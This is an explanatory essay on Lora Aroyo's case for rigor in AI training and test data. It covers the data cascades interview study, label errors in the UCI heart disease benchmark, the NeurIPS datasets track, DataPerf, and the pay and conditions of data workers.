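# Lora Aroyo's case for data excellence in AI

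## What Aroyo argues and what she means by data excellence

Lora Aroyo is a computer scientist who studies where the data behind artificial intelligence comes from, who labels it, and how to judge its quality. She was a full professor at VU University Amsterdam, where she headed a research group on user-centric data science. With IBM's Watson team, she developed CrowdTruth, a method of collecting judgments from many people online that treats their disagreements as information. She then moved to Google. Her staff page, Google Research's *Lora Aroyo*, lists her as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, where she leads a team called Data Excellence for Evaluating Responsibly and has led safety evaluations of models such as Gemini. Since 2020, she and several co-authors have argued that the field neglects the data behind AI systems, and that this data deserves the rigor engineers give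 to models and code.

An email spam filter can illustrate the vocabulary. To build one, engineers collect several thousand old emails and pay people, called raters, to mark each one as spam or not spam. This marking is called annotation. Most of the marked emails become training data, which the program learns from by adjusting itself until its output matches the raters' marks. The engineers hold back the rest as test data, run the finished filter on it and count how often the filter and the raters agree. A fixed set of test emails that several companies use to compare their filters is a benchmark. The raters' marks are treated as the correct answer in both training and testing, and people in the field call them the ground truth, but they can be wrong. If a tired rater marks a bank's genuine warning as spam, the filter either learns from that mistake in training or is marked wrong in testing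 for letting the warning through. Data work is the collecting, labelling, cleaning, documenting and maintaining of all this data.

In October 2020 Aroyo, Praveen Paritosh of Google, Matthew Lease of the University of Texas at Austin and Mike Schaekermann of Amazon held the first Data Excellence Workshop, which drew over 100 participants from 60 institutions. The same year, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, she gave an invited talk, *Data Excellence*, and Paritosh gave a companion talk, *Achieving Data Excellence*. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan, Aroyo and four others published an interview study of "data cascades", in which an early fault in the data causes a chain of harmful effects later. The main written statement of the case is *Data Excellence for AI* (2021), a short article by the four workshop organizers that appeared in the magazine *Interactions* in 2022. Aroyo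 gave the opening keynote of NeurIPS in 2023, *The Many Faces of Responsible AI*, in which she asked the field to treat disagreement among raters as signal.

Most of these ideas are not Aroyo's alone. The abstract of her 2020 talk shares whole sentences with the Data Excellence Workshop's call for papers, *DEW2020* (2020), which was published under four names.

### The argument, step by step

Laid out as premises, the case that Aroyo and colleagues make looks like this:

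1. Data fixes what a model learns, and it also fixes how anyone measures the model's progress.
2. Researchers put their effort into criticizing and improving models, and rarely do the same for data.
3. Data work earns little reward, and many practitioners see it as tedious preparation for the real job. Faults therefore enter early, and they tend to surface late.
4. Processes, standards, infrastructure and incentives, of the kind that software engineers built up over decades, can prevent many of these faults.
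5. So data deserves rigor equal to that which code and models receive.

The opening premise applies to test data as well as training data. If raters wrongly mark every newsletter as spam, the mistake appears in both the training and test sets, so a filter that learns it still scores well. This is why the four authors object to using a model's performance as a proxy for the quality of its data.

For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organizations, more than half of them in automotive and other safety-critical work. Some said that one team owns a data source, another owns a model and a third owns a check, but nobody is responsible for the whole chain. A defect can then pass through several stages, each of which looks correct, before anyone notices it. These accounts show how defects can surface late without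 anyone being careless, though 16 interviews are too few to show how common this is.

Aroyo's conclusion that data needs equal rigor is less well supported than the rest of her argument. The premises that data matters and that some of its faults are preventable support more checking wherever a check is less trouble than the fault it would catch. Equal rigor is a stronger demand and needs a further reason. Aroyo gives one in the abstract of her talk, Google Research's *Data Excellence*, where she says that where good data exists today, it is because particular people were expert, diligent or proud of their work. She thinks it is dangerous for a society that relies more and more on automation to depend on having such people, and she wants the industry to codify what they do. This argument from risk holds even if the average dataset is fine.

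### Four properties, each with a hard case

The organizers opened the 2020 workshop by defining excellent data as data that accurately represents a phenomenon, is collected, stored and used responsibly, can be maintained over time and reused across applications, and has empirical and explanatory power. They also named four properties for researchers to study: validity, reliability, fidelity and maintainability. The two lists overlap, but the definition doesn't mention reliability separately, and the properties don't include responsible handling. Together they are more a research programme than a finished standard, and the properties are the part that anyone can test.

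Validity is how well the data helps to explain things related to the phenomenon it is meant to capture. Researchers usually check it by correlating the data with something outside the dataset, since, as the Data Excellence Workshop organizers write, "you cannot validate the data by itself!" Education researchers, for instance, check whether school grades correlate with students' later outcomes.

Suppose the instructions for the spam filter tell raters to mark every email with an "unsubscribe" link as spam. Two teams in two cities will produce identical labels, but both will mislabel plenty of wanted mail that has such a link. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They found that teams rely on agreement as their main sign of quality, although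 raters can agree when they all misread the concept or follow the same bad instruction.

Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020) raise a more serious version of this problem in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* when they ask whether arrests represent crimes. Different clerks counting the same arrests will get the same total, but that total depends on where the police patrol as well as on who offends. A model trained on such records may predict arrests very well, and only an independent measure of crime, such as a survey of victims, could reveal that it isn't predicting crime.

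Data is reliable if collecting it again in the same way would produce the same data. Aroyo and colleagues treat reliability as the internal side of validity, and they argue that irreproducible data lets people reach whatever conclusion they like behind a "facade of being data-driven".

But a team can increase reliability by sacrificing something else. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had annotated trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as remarks that sexualized a woman. Witnesses and lawyers interrupt each other, so raters who worked sentence by sentence could not tell whether to mark one exchange once or three times. The team enlarged the unit of text because it judged that this would increase agreement, but it could then no longer count how often a remark recurred. A jury may well be influenced more by an insinuation it hears five times than by one it hears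 once. The four properties give no ranking for such a case. The researcher thought the choice depended on what the team was prioritizing. That seems right, and it means that a high reliability figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the team gave up to get it.

Fidelity is how fully and accurately a dataset represents the real phenomenon. Users often assume that the dataset represents it completely, which according to Aroyo and colleagues "is almost never the case". For example, a program that learns about sentiment from sentences sampled from Wikipedia may do badly on news articles.

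Their subtler example is a test set that contains data from users who are also in the training set. Even if every record is accurate, the test can still be misleading, because the model can do well by recognizing people it saw in training. The same problem occurs in a popular copy of the UCI Heart Disease data, a standard benchmark for teaching and research built from patient records that four centers collected in the 1980s. In *Typical Angina, Reversed*, Pattabhi (2026) counted 1,025 rows in that copy but only 302 different patients, an average of more than three rows per patient. If an analyst sends a random fifth of the rows to the test set, a test row whose patient appears three times has about a 96 percent chance of having a copy in the training set. The resulting score is a poor measure of how well the model would do on a patient it has never seen.

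Even so, having the same users in the training and test data is not always a fault. A phone keyboard that learns from its owner's messages will keep serving that owner, so a fair test should include newer messages from people whose earlier messages it was trained on. Whether a split of the data is faithful depends on the use it has to imitate. This is in some tension with the definition's requirement that data be reusable across applications.

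Maintainability, finally, is whether people can keep a dataset correct and usable over time. The same heart data contained an error that no one had noticed for decades. One column records the type of chest pain as a number from 1 to 4. According to the documentation, 1 means typical angina, the classic chest pain of heart disease, and 4 means no symptoms. Pattabhi showed that the codes run the other way, and that the wrong labels were already in use by 1990. Checking predictive accuracy would not have revealed the error, because labels don't affect a model that sees only the numbers. A standard logistic regression makes identical predictions under either reading. But the labels do affect how people interpret the results. In a sample of papers that use these data, Pattabhi found 32 that say whether a named type of chest pain points toward or away from heart disease. In 25 of them, the stated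 direction contradicts the corrected labels. Nine papers gave a medical explanation for a pattern that the documentation error had produced.

The workshop organizers had written in 2020 that data should have clear owners and good documentation, and that nobody should copy it without recording why. The heart data are a good example of why each of these matters. An owner who corrected the original page today would still have to find the copies, two of which have the wrong labels and about 400,000 downloads in total. The same correction would not work for every copy, because in the one with the repeated patients, the codes at the two ends of the scale had already been swapped and the outcome column reversed. Applying the general fix there would introduce a new error.

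### Borrowing from software engineering

Aroyo and her co-organizers look to software engineering for a remedy. In their call for papers, they cite spacecraft that exploded in the 1960s and 1990s because of missing hyphens in source code and floating-point overflows, in which a number becomes too large for the space a program has set aside for it. Engineers studied such disasters and developed processes such as code review, standards such as coding conventions, infrastructure for debugging, and incentives that favor careful checking over a hasty release. The organizers wrote that data had no such framework, and they feared that data disasters would happen before one was developed.

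Hutchinson and colleagues, all at Google, had already worked out much of what a framework might contain. They give every dataset five documents, each with a counterpart in software practice: a requirements specification, a design document, an implementation diary, a testing report and a maintenance plan. The requirements come first and have a named owner, because teams like to start collecting data right away. As part of testing, someone plays the attacker and tries to make the dataset fail by looking for privacy leaks or stereotypes. Hutchinson and colleagues also say that a team should not create a dataset if it can neither maintain it nor accept the risks of neglecting it.

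Aroyo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no standardized metrics existed for how well a dataset matches the world, but some of the missing standards have since begun to appear. In September 2026 the European standards body ETSI published 18 metrics for data quality in AI systems, and trials on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias, as Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*.

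The analogy fits less well when it comes to testing. Andrea Olgiati, who spoke at the workshop, proposed that unit tests for data should cover both syntax (are the labels in the right format?) and semantics (do they have the right meaning and magnitude?). The heart data pass the syntax test, since every code is a whole number from 1 to 4. To show that the documented meanings were wrong, Pattabhi needed sources outside the benchmark file. The original 1986 study of the Cleveland patients included a table of chest pain by sex and disease. None of its 16 cells matches the file under the documented labels, but 15 match when the labels are reversed. For the other three sites, older raw records state whether the pain was behind the breastbone, came on with exertion and eased with rest. Of the patients whose code supposedly meant "no symptoms", 93 to 96 percent had all three features. A script that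 checked formats would never have caught the error, but a cardiologist might have become suspicious sooner, because the file appeared to show that people without chest pain were the most likely to be ill.

An engineer can usually check code against its specification, for example by checking that a sorting routine returns a sorted list. Hutchinson and colleagues want data to have specifications too, but a dataset can meet every written requirement and still misdescribe the world. Software can have the same problem, since a program can correctly implement a mistaken specification, but the problem is greater for data. An engineer can write down in advance nearly everything people want from a sorting routine. People want arrest records to reflect crime accurately, but writing that down does not help anyone check whether they do.

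Checking data against the world also takes a lot of work, which tempts teams to check it with a model trained on the same data. An automotive engineer told Gopinath and colleagues about lane markings that annotators had put in the wrong place in laser-scan data. No script could detect the error, and there were too many markings for people to inspect. The team therefore trained a model on the annotations and treated unusually large model errors as signs of wrong annotations. This method finds mistakes on a scale that human reviewers could not match. But because the model learned from the same kind of annotations, it misses errors that run through all of them, and those errors go back into training.

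Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, prefers a different analogy. Its *What Data‑Centric AI is Not* describes the work as "data management not software development" and takes as its model the relational database, which freed banks from tangles of separate code. The group's advice differs less than its analogy, since it also calls for monitoring, maintenance and "common sense engineering".

### Science, engineering or a bargain

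The workshop's participants debated whether data work is a science or a branch of engineering, and found both comparisons useful. Engineering starts from a goal and science from curiosity. Participants who thought of data as science worried about whether anyone could reproduce a data collection, and about how to measure performance on the task itself rather than on the benchmark. Those who thought of it as engineering asked how to write data requirements that other people could follow. Hutchinson and colleagues favor the engineering view. They see a dataset as a simplified and fallible model of reality, which people build for a purpose and should judge by that purpose. The organizers' definition combines the scientific concerns of accurate representation and explanatory power with the engineering concerns of maintenance and reuse.

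Peter Hallinan, another invited speaker, took the engineering view to its logical conclusion. In Aroyo and colleagues' account of his talk, data excellence is the optimal trade-off between quality, cost and speed, within fixed constraints such as privacy and product requirements. By this definition, a rough dataset can be excellent. If the spam filter's raters get one label in fifty wrong and users hardly notice, a second round of annotation would be a waste, however much it improved accuracy. Hallinan's definition also gives a way to decide how much documentation is enough when a deadline is close, a question that participants raised and the organizers' definition leaves open.

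But Hallinan's bargain has a weakness, which the workshop's own call for papers had described. Buyers can easily tell what a dataset cost and how quickly it arrived, but its quality is much harder to see. The organizers compared the trade in crowdsourced labels to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will not pay extra for good ones, so honest sellers leave. A manager who tries to balance quality, cost and speed, but can measure only cost and speed, will end up with data that is cheap and quick. The balance may also leave out some of the costs, since the team that saves money on labels is often not the one that bears the consequences of a failure. The bargain makes sense for someone who already has trustworthy measures of validity, reliability and fidelity, which the organizers were asking the field to develop.

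## The 2021 interview study of data cascades

The best-known evidence that faults enter data early and surface late comes from one interview study, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania et al., 2021). The researchers interviewed 53 people who build AI systems about their data and what had gone wrong with it. Nithya Sambasivan was the first of six authors and Aroyo the last, and all six were then at Google Research. The title quotes a participant who worked on healthcare in India.

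### The interviews

The team held the interviews between May and July 2020, remotely because of the pandemic. Each lasted about 75 minutes and was semi-structured, meaning the interviewer had a list of topics but could follow up on whatever came up. The topics included where the data came from, how participants judged its quality, what happened when the quality was poor, and who got rewarded for what. Of the participants, 23 lived or worked mainly on projects in India, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West Africa (ten of these in Nigeria). All worked on "high-stakes" AI, meaning uses that affect the safety or welfare of living beings, such as cancer diagnosis, landslide detection and loans. Just over half worked at startups.

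The team recruited participants through developer communities, mailing lists, professional networks and personal contacts. Some of the recruitment used snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others. The sampling was also purposive, meaning that the researchers chose people for their relevant experience rather than at random.

Two members of the team then read all the transcripts several times and independently proposed categories, with a description and examples for each. The group refined these into three broad categories (the characteristics of cascades, the factors behind them and their types) and 18 narrower ones. The percentages come from coding each transcript for the problems the interviewee had experienced.

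### One cascade from start to finish

Sambasivan and colleagues define data cascades as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues", which leave a team with technical debt. "Downstream" means at a later stage in the process of collecting data, labelling it, training a model and using it. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the term "technical debt" in 1992 to describe how shortcuts in software create extra work later, much as a loan accrues interest.

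One participant's team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, so that wildlife patrols could go there. Its data was missing most of the actual poaching attacks, but the team discovered this only after the model was in use, when patrollers disputed the locations it predicted and the team worked with them further. The patrols were already stretched, so sending them to the wrong places could leave other areas open to poachers. The researchers describe this as a risk, not a recorded outcome.

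An error like this could also reinforce itself. Poaching records, like arrest records, depend on where patrols go, so if the team retrained the model on records from misdirected patrols, the same areas would seem even more dangerous.

Of the 53 participants, 49 (92 percent) had experienced at least one cascade, and 24 (45.3 percent) had experienced two or more. The damage ranged from wasted effort to harming the people a system was supposed to help. Some of the worst cascades took two or three years to appear.

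### Four types of cascade

The researchers sort cascades into four types, and one person could report several. They published the results as percentages, which convert to the following numbers of people:

| Type of cascade | India (of 23) | East and West Africa (of 14) | US (of 16) | All (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittleness of the physical world | 13 | 6 | 10 | 29 (54.7%) |
| Too little domain expertise | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 (43.4%) |
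| Conflicting rewards | 7 | 8 | 2 | 17 (32.1%) |
| Poor documentation across organizations | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 (20.8%) |

**Brittleness of the physical world.** The most common type of data cascade begins when developers train a model on clean data and then run it in messy conditions. About three quarters of the participants used hardware such as cameras or sensors to gather data, often under controlled conditions. On a road safety project in India, bad weather could move a camera slightly, and the model would then fail to detect traffic violations. Another participant said that a drop of oil or water can blur a medical image, which a model may then mistake for cancer. These cascades usually show up as a drop in the performance of a system already in use, and they took longer to appear than any other type.

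A few developers protected their models by deliberately adding noisy images to the training data. One of them said that the quality of the dataset goes down but the model gets better. Adding noisy images, such as blurred ones, lowers quality only in the sense of tidiness. It makes the dataset more faithful to actual use, where the model will also receive blurred images.

One cause of data cascades was too little domain expertise, as with the poaching model. Developers often had to decide which records to discard or merge, and what counted as a correct label, in fields they didn't know. They tended to consult experts only once a model was misbehaving, so they learned of problems through poor performance or a belated conversation with an expert. In another case, a participant in India used insurance companies' past decisions to accept or reject claims as ground truth, and thought that 10 to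 15 percent of them were wrong. Nobody could go back and correct the historical records. More expertise might not have solved this problem, because people in the insurance business had made the decisions, and the participant pointed out that two people can differ over whether to accept a claim.

Some data cascades came from conflicting rewards. Nurses, patrollers and farmers often collected the data on top of their ordinary jobs, for little or no extra pay. On one wildlife project, field workers often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded data every hour instead of every five minutes, as the model required. The developer called the resulting data useless. Teams usually discovered such problems well into deployment, when the system performed poorly or their relationship with their partners soured.

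A community health worker in India said they had lost interest in data collection because the salary was 3,000 rupees a month and collecting good data hadn't raised it. But some field workers who were paid per task made up data, and in a few projects, high payments led people to collect too much of one kind. One healthcare project had more success by showing its field partners live indicators of data quality, and they began to consider quality as they worked.

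**Poor documentation across organizations.** Data can lose its meaning when it passes between organizations without a record of how it was collected. A participant in the United States lost four months of medical robotics data because collection details were missing and collaborators had reorganized the data without understanding its context. Teams found such faults mostly by chance, while reviewing records by hand. By contrast, an aquaculture team collecting data in Nordic waters had recorded the time of a lunch break in its field notes, and that detail saved a large part of the dataset when a problem turned up later.

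The large regional differences in percentages rest on small numbers of people. In the African group, 57.1 percent of participants (eight people) reported conflicting rewards, compared with 12.5 percent (two people) in the American group. If these were random samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifty. But the samples were not random, and this is the widest of the dozen regional comparisons that the table allows. Two fewer reports of documentation problems from the African group would have cut its share from 35.7 to 21.4 percent.

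A plausible reason for the gap in rewards is that the American participants largely relied on existing sources such as satellites and public datasets, while most of those in India and Africa collected data from scratch with field partners. Developers who don't ask nurses to enter data can't come into conflict with them over it. But this can't fully explain the gap, because the Indian figure is closer to the American one than to the African one.

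### Why cascades happen

Participants gave several reasons for poor data work, beginning with incentives. New models led to publications, citations and jobs, whereas improvements to data were hard to track and brought little credit. Clients expected "magic" and were reluctant to pay for careful data collection, so some developers tuned their models to do well in demonstrations.

Education was another cause of data cascades. Courses taught students to build models on small, tidy datasets, such as the UCI census data, and rarely covered how to collect data, train raters or write documentation. "In real life, we never see clean data," said a participant who worked on healthcare in West Africa. Some teaching datasets that look clean also contain errors, such as the reversed labels in the heart disease data.

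Data was also scarce. Of the 53 participants, 39 (74 percent) had to collect data from scratch. Many admitted they were unprepared for this, and some gave up on projects as a result. Data borrowed from elsewhere could also be unsuitable. A clean-energy developer trained a model on satellite data from the northeastern United States but couldn't apply it to the intended location, where the terrain, clouds and pollution were different.

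Scarcity fits the argument about neglect less well than the other two causes do. A company can start promoting people for good data work, and a university can change its courses, but neither change will produce malaria records in a district where nobody has kept any. Both might still help the people who have to start collecting them.

### How far the findings go

The interviews are good evidence that data cascades happen and of how they unfold, because a few detailed accounts are enough to show this and the researchers gathered many. The percentages deserve much less weight. The team chose people with relevant experience and asked them directly about the effects of data problems, so most could be expected to have some to report. The definition of a cascade is also broad enough to include both wasted time and injured patients. The 92 percent figure is the share of interviewees who described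 at least one cascade (49 of 53), not an estimate of how common cascades are in AI.

The study also had no comparison group. Only four participants reported no cascade, far too few to show whether teams that value data work have fewer cascades. The researchers say that cascades are often avoidable, and that the teams with the fewest ran their models frequently, worked closely with experts and field partners, kept clear documentation and monitored incoming data. They give no numbers for this pattern, and they add that avoiding cascades depends on outside resources, such as accessible experts, money, time and stable regulations. Those habits may well prevent cascades, but it may also be that well-funded teams have both better habits and fewer problems.

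Sambasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the pandemic kept them from watching people at work, so they relied on what participants told them. They defend these self-reports as valid because they covered the themes through multiple questions and asked for examples. This is a reasonable defense of the individual cases, since a developer who can explain which setting was wrong and what it broke is probably describing something real. It is a weaker defense of the counts, which depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Participants also couldn't report cascades they hadn't yet noticed, so the true number among these 53 people could be higher.

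The researchers also decided not to calculate how often their coders agreed, because they saw the codes as part of their process and not its product. Many qualitative researchers do the same, which makes sense for a list of themes. But the paper makes the codes a product by reporting them as percentages with a decimal place. A reader might reasonably want to know whether a second coder would also have counted 29 people in the largest group, or only 24. Aroyo and her fellow workshop organizers ask the same question about datasets.

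The findings also predate the spread of today's language models. Only five participants worked mainly on language, while 21 worked on computer vision. The researchers limit their analysis to high-stakes projects and say only that they believe similar problems may exist throughout AI development. Sambasivan (2021), in *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, a post on Google's research blog, goes a little further and describes the work as the first the team knew of to "formalize, measure, and discuss" cascades. The study did formalize cascades, but "measure" is too strong because it only counted self-reports.

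### Later evidence

Gopinath and colleagues, who held 16 interviews between April and June 2026, consider their findings consistent with data cascades. They also extend the idea, arguing that faults spread even in organizations with mature development practices because a fault is hard to trace once it has become part of a model's behavior. One participant described vehicles in which a single model turns camera images into driving actions. When such a vehicle makes a mistake, engineers struggle to tell whether the cause is the images, the training data or the model.

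Their most striking case came from a product owner who works with crash data. The most severe impacts destroy the vehicle's recording hardware, so a team can study 10,000 crashes and believe it understands them without having data from the worst ones. The product owner estimated that the team lacks the most important 10 percent of crashes, which account for 95 percent of fatal accidents. The figures are only one person's estimate, but the mechanism is clear and has little to do with undervaluing data work. The 2021 paper attributes cascades largely to practices that undervalue data. The crash case suggests that some cascades would happen even in a field that valued data highly, although a team that did might be quicker to ask which crashes were missing.

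Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, come closer to measuring how faults spread. They studied datasets for post-training, the stage at which developers refine a language model after it has learned from a huge body of text. Developers usually make these datasets by copying, rewriting and combining older ones. Li and colleagues started with 83 popular datasets and had AI agents read the documentation, papers and blog posts about each to work out which earlier datasets it drew on. The agents then did the same for those sources, and passed uncertain cases to human experts. This produced a family tree of 430 datasets with 971 links between them.

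The researchers found 19 datasets that contained questions from benchmarks. A model trained on such a dataset can score well through memorization, as with the repeated patients in the heart data. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95 percent of the questions in the mathematics benchmark Omni-Math. The questions came from contaminated sources, and the dataset's creators had not explicitly included the benchmark. Repetition spread in a similar way. In the dataset open-instruct-v1, 46.48 percent of the material was redundant because the dataset drew on both a source and a larger collection that already contained it.

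These figures don't depend on anyone's memory, and they concern the kind of data that developers use for language models. Like the problems described in the 2021 paper, the Omni-Math questions entered early, passed unnoticed from one dataset to the next, and can end up inflating a test score. Whether they do any harm depends on whether anyone trains a model on Caco-1.3M and then reports its result on Omni-Math. Li and colleagues chose their starting datasets for their downloads, likes and citations, so the figures are weak evidence about obscure ones. Their agents also worked from written sources and could easily miss a link that nobody had recorded. Poor documentation, which 11 participants had complained about in 2020, therefore also makes its effects harder to measure.

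## Whether data work is still neglected, and whether that is a mistake

Around 2020, Aroyo and her co-authors argued that the field neglected data. They meant that data work brought little prestige and attracted little money, and that people often did it carelessly. AI companies now spend heavily on data, and a leading conference has a large track for it. But published papers still often leave out the information readers need to judge the labels.

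### Prestige

NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences, and a paper there can help a researcher get a job. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung wrote that the conference had recently been accepting fewer than five papers a year that focused on new datasets. They opened by citing the data cascades study and proposed a separate track, where reviewers would check, among other things, how the data had been collected and whether it would stay available. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) reported that the track received 484 submissions in its first year and accepted 174. They roughly estimated that four in five of the accepted papers introduced a new dataset, which is about 140 papers.

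Submissions then rose to 987 in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The whole conference was growing in those years, which probably explains some of the rise. The acceptance rate may be better evidence of the track's standing. In 2024 it was 25.3 percent, against 25.8 percent in the main track, so the data track doesn't look easier to get into.

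Aroyo co-chaired the track in 2024 and 2025, according to Google Research. In 2025 the track began requiring authors to put their datasets in a lasting public repository and describe them in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. A Croissant file gives basic facts such as the dataset's name, license and web location. An extension for "responsible AI" covers how the authors collected the data, what biases it has and whether it contains sensitive material. Few authors used the extension that year, according to NeurIPS. Of the 155 reviewers who answered a survey, 11 percent had judged the datasets from the papers alone, without inspecting the data directly. Some authors complained that reviewers still cared more about new methods than about real-world impact, even in a track created for data.

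The chairs made the responsible-AI fields compulsory for NeurIPS 2026. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, say that the track will flag any dataset submission that lacks them. That is a mild penalty compared with the one for inaccessible data, which can get a paper rejected without review under the same year's call for papers. Any form is also limited, because software can check that an author wrote something under "biases" but not that it is true.

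The track also changed its name in 2026, from Datasets and Benchmarks to Evaluations and Datasets. Authors must now say what claims a dataset can support and under what assumptions, and releasing a large collection of data without this information is not enough (NeurIPS, 2026). This requirement is close to what Aroyo and her fellow workshop organizers mean by validity, and it applies to training data as well as test data, though the new name could be seen as a demotion for datasets.

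However, the track rewards novelty. Audits of existing datasets are welcome, so a study like Pattabhi's of the heart disease data would qualify, but someone who keeps a dataset correct for ten years has nothing new to submit.

### Competing on data

Aroyo also helped to found DataPerf, which tries to give data work a leaderboard, something that has long drawn researchers to models. In an ordinary machine-learning contest, everyone gets the same data and submits a model, whereas DataPerf fixes the model and lets contestants change the data. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) describes five such contests and an earlier trial that used images of Roman numerals. In that trial, contestants raised the model's accuracy from 64.4 to 85.8 percent by changing only the data, compared with a human level of 90.2 percent.

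One of the five contests is about finding wrong labels. Contestants get a set of images, each labeled for whether it shows a certain thing. The organizers have deliberately corrupted some labels, either by flipping them at random or by replacing a human label with a machine's. Checking every image would take too long, so each contestant submits a program that ranks the images by how much harm their labels seem to do. The organizers correct the labels in that order, retraining the same classifier after each step, and stop when it reaches 95 percent of the accuracy it would have with clean labels. The score is the share of images they had to check, so lower is better.

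Checking images in random order gives a score of 51.75 percent, while a method called DataScope gets 15.54 percent. On a set of 1,000 images, that means checking about 518 images in random order or about 155 with DataScope.

DataScope is based on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. An image's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy from adding it to the training set, taken over all the orders in which the images could be added. An image with a wrong label tends to lower accuracy, so it gets a low value and goes to the front of the queue. Calculating the exact values is impractical for any real dataset because N images form 2^N possible subsets, which for 300 images is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. DataScope therefore computes a fast approximation.

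This saves human effort, but it depends on careful data that someone has already made. Contestants receive a second, smaller set of correctly labelled images, and without it they would have no reliable way to tell which training labels do harm. The spoiled labels are also scattered errors. If a bad instruction had instead misled all the raters, including those who labelled the smaller set, the wrong labels would look helpful.

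DataPerf also fits poorly with Aroyo's other work. She and her fellow workshop organizers object to using a model's performance as a proxy for the quality of its data, but most DataPerf contests score data this way. The contests can show that one dataset is more useful than another for a given model and test, but not that the test measures the right thing. That limitation may be acceptable if the contests get people to compete on data at all, but someone else still has to check whether the tests are valid.

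### Money and working conditions

The claim that nobody wants to pay for data no longer holds, at least for the largest AI companies. Mercor, a startup that hires professionals to write and grade training material, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of it, roughly $560 million, came from companies that build large AI models, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Its competitors Surge and Scale AI reportedly took in over $1 billion and $870 million in 2024, according to *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article from The Verge. The six largest Chinese labs also spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

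High spending doesn't guarantee good data. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that some Chinese model companies have started to train models with and without the data they bought, to see what it adds, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. This is the "market for lemons" that the workshop organizers described in 2020. Another DataPerf contest simulates the problem by giving contestants a fixed budget and showing them only five examples and some summary statistics from each seller. In all five simulated markets, buying from every seller produced a better model than buying everything from one, which suggests that spreading purchases can help buyers who can't tell good data from bad.

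The money also reaches workers very unevenly. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Surge paid around $30 an hour, and workers have sued both Surge and Scale in California, alleging misclassification and unpaid wages. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts Mercor's payments at over $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors. That is about $133 a day each on average, but such an average can include a few well-paid lawyers and many people waiting for tasks.

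Workers at the other end include the Kenyan labellers whom Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes as still underpaid. They have formed a Data Labelers Association to fight for better treatment. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) calls such work essential but "largely precarious and invisible". In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, American data workers also described low wages, unpaid training time, time pressure and unclear standards for judging their work. Unions and campaigners have an interest in finding the worst cases, so these accounts are weak evidence of how the typical rater fares.

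They do support the criticism that the language of data excellence treats workers as a source of error. A company can measure agreement, throw out weak raters and publish an exemplary datasheet while paying very little. The criticism partly applies to the 2021 interview study. Sambasivan and colleagues noted low pay, but mainly as a cause of bad data, and they interviewed people who build AI systems. If a firm could get equally good labels for half the wage, the workshop's four properties would give no reason to object. The workshop's definition also asks for responsible collection, which could cover fair pay, but only if someone explicitly includes it.

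Treating raters decently often improves data quality too. Raters who train on their own time, under pressure and without clear standards, will probably produce worse labels. That is a good practical argument for treating them better, but it shouldn't have to be the only argument.

### Care

How carefully people do data work is harder to observe than how much they spend on it. The best recent evidence comes from natural language processing (NLP) papers, whose authors are supposed to describe how they got their labels. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 containing 2,667 annotation tasks, each a set of people labelling the same data under the same instructions. They used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to record which of 26 kinds of detail the papers gave for each task.

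| Detail | Share of tasks for which authors reported it |
|---|---|
| How they recruited the raters | 90.4% |
| The raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| The guidelines, released to readers | 34.1% |
| Raters' proficiency in the language | 24.0% |
| Training given to raters | 18.7% |

Authors usually report who did the work and how much there was. They much less often include the information readers need to judge whether the raters understood the task. Without the guidelines, for instance, nobody outside the team can spot a bad instruction.

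The researchers also scored each task by dividing the number of relevant details that the authors reported by the number that they could have reported. A task with only one rater, for example, was not marked down for leaving out agreement between raters. Tasks that produced a new dataset scored consistently higher than tasks in which people judged the output of a model. If anything, those judgments need fuller reporting, since a paper's central claim that one system beats another may rest entirely on them.

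In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotation. To see whether it helped, the researchers extended the pre-2022 trend in scores and compared the later scores with it. Scores had been climbing steadily since 2018. They made a modest jump in 2022, too small to be clear evidence of an immediate effect, and then rose more slowly than before. The number of model evaluations was growing fast in those years, which could have lowered the average, but scores for dataset papers levelled off at about the same time. This doesn't prove that the checklist failed, because a similar one had appeared at NeurIPS in 2021 and authors may already have changed their habits. But it suggests that a form alone won't bring much improvement, and that caution applies to the new NeurIPS fields too.

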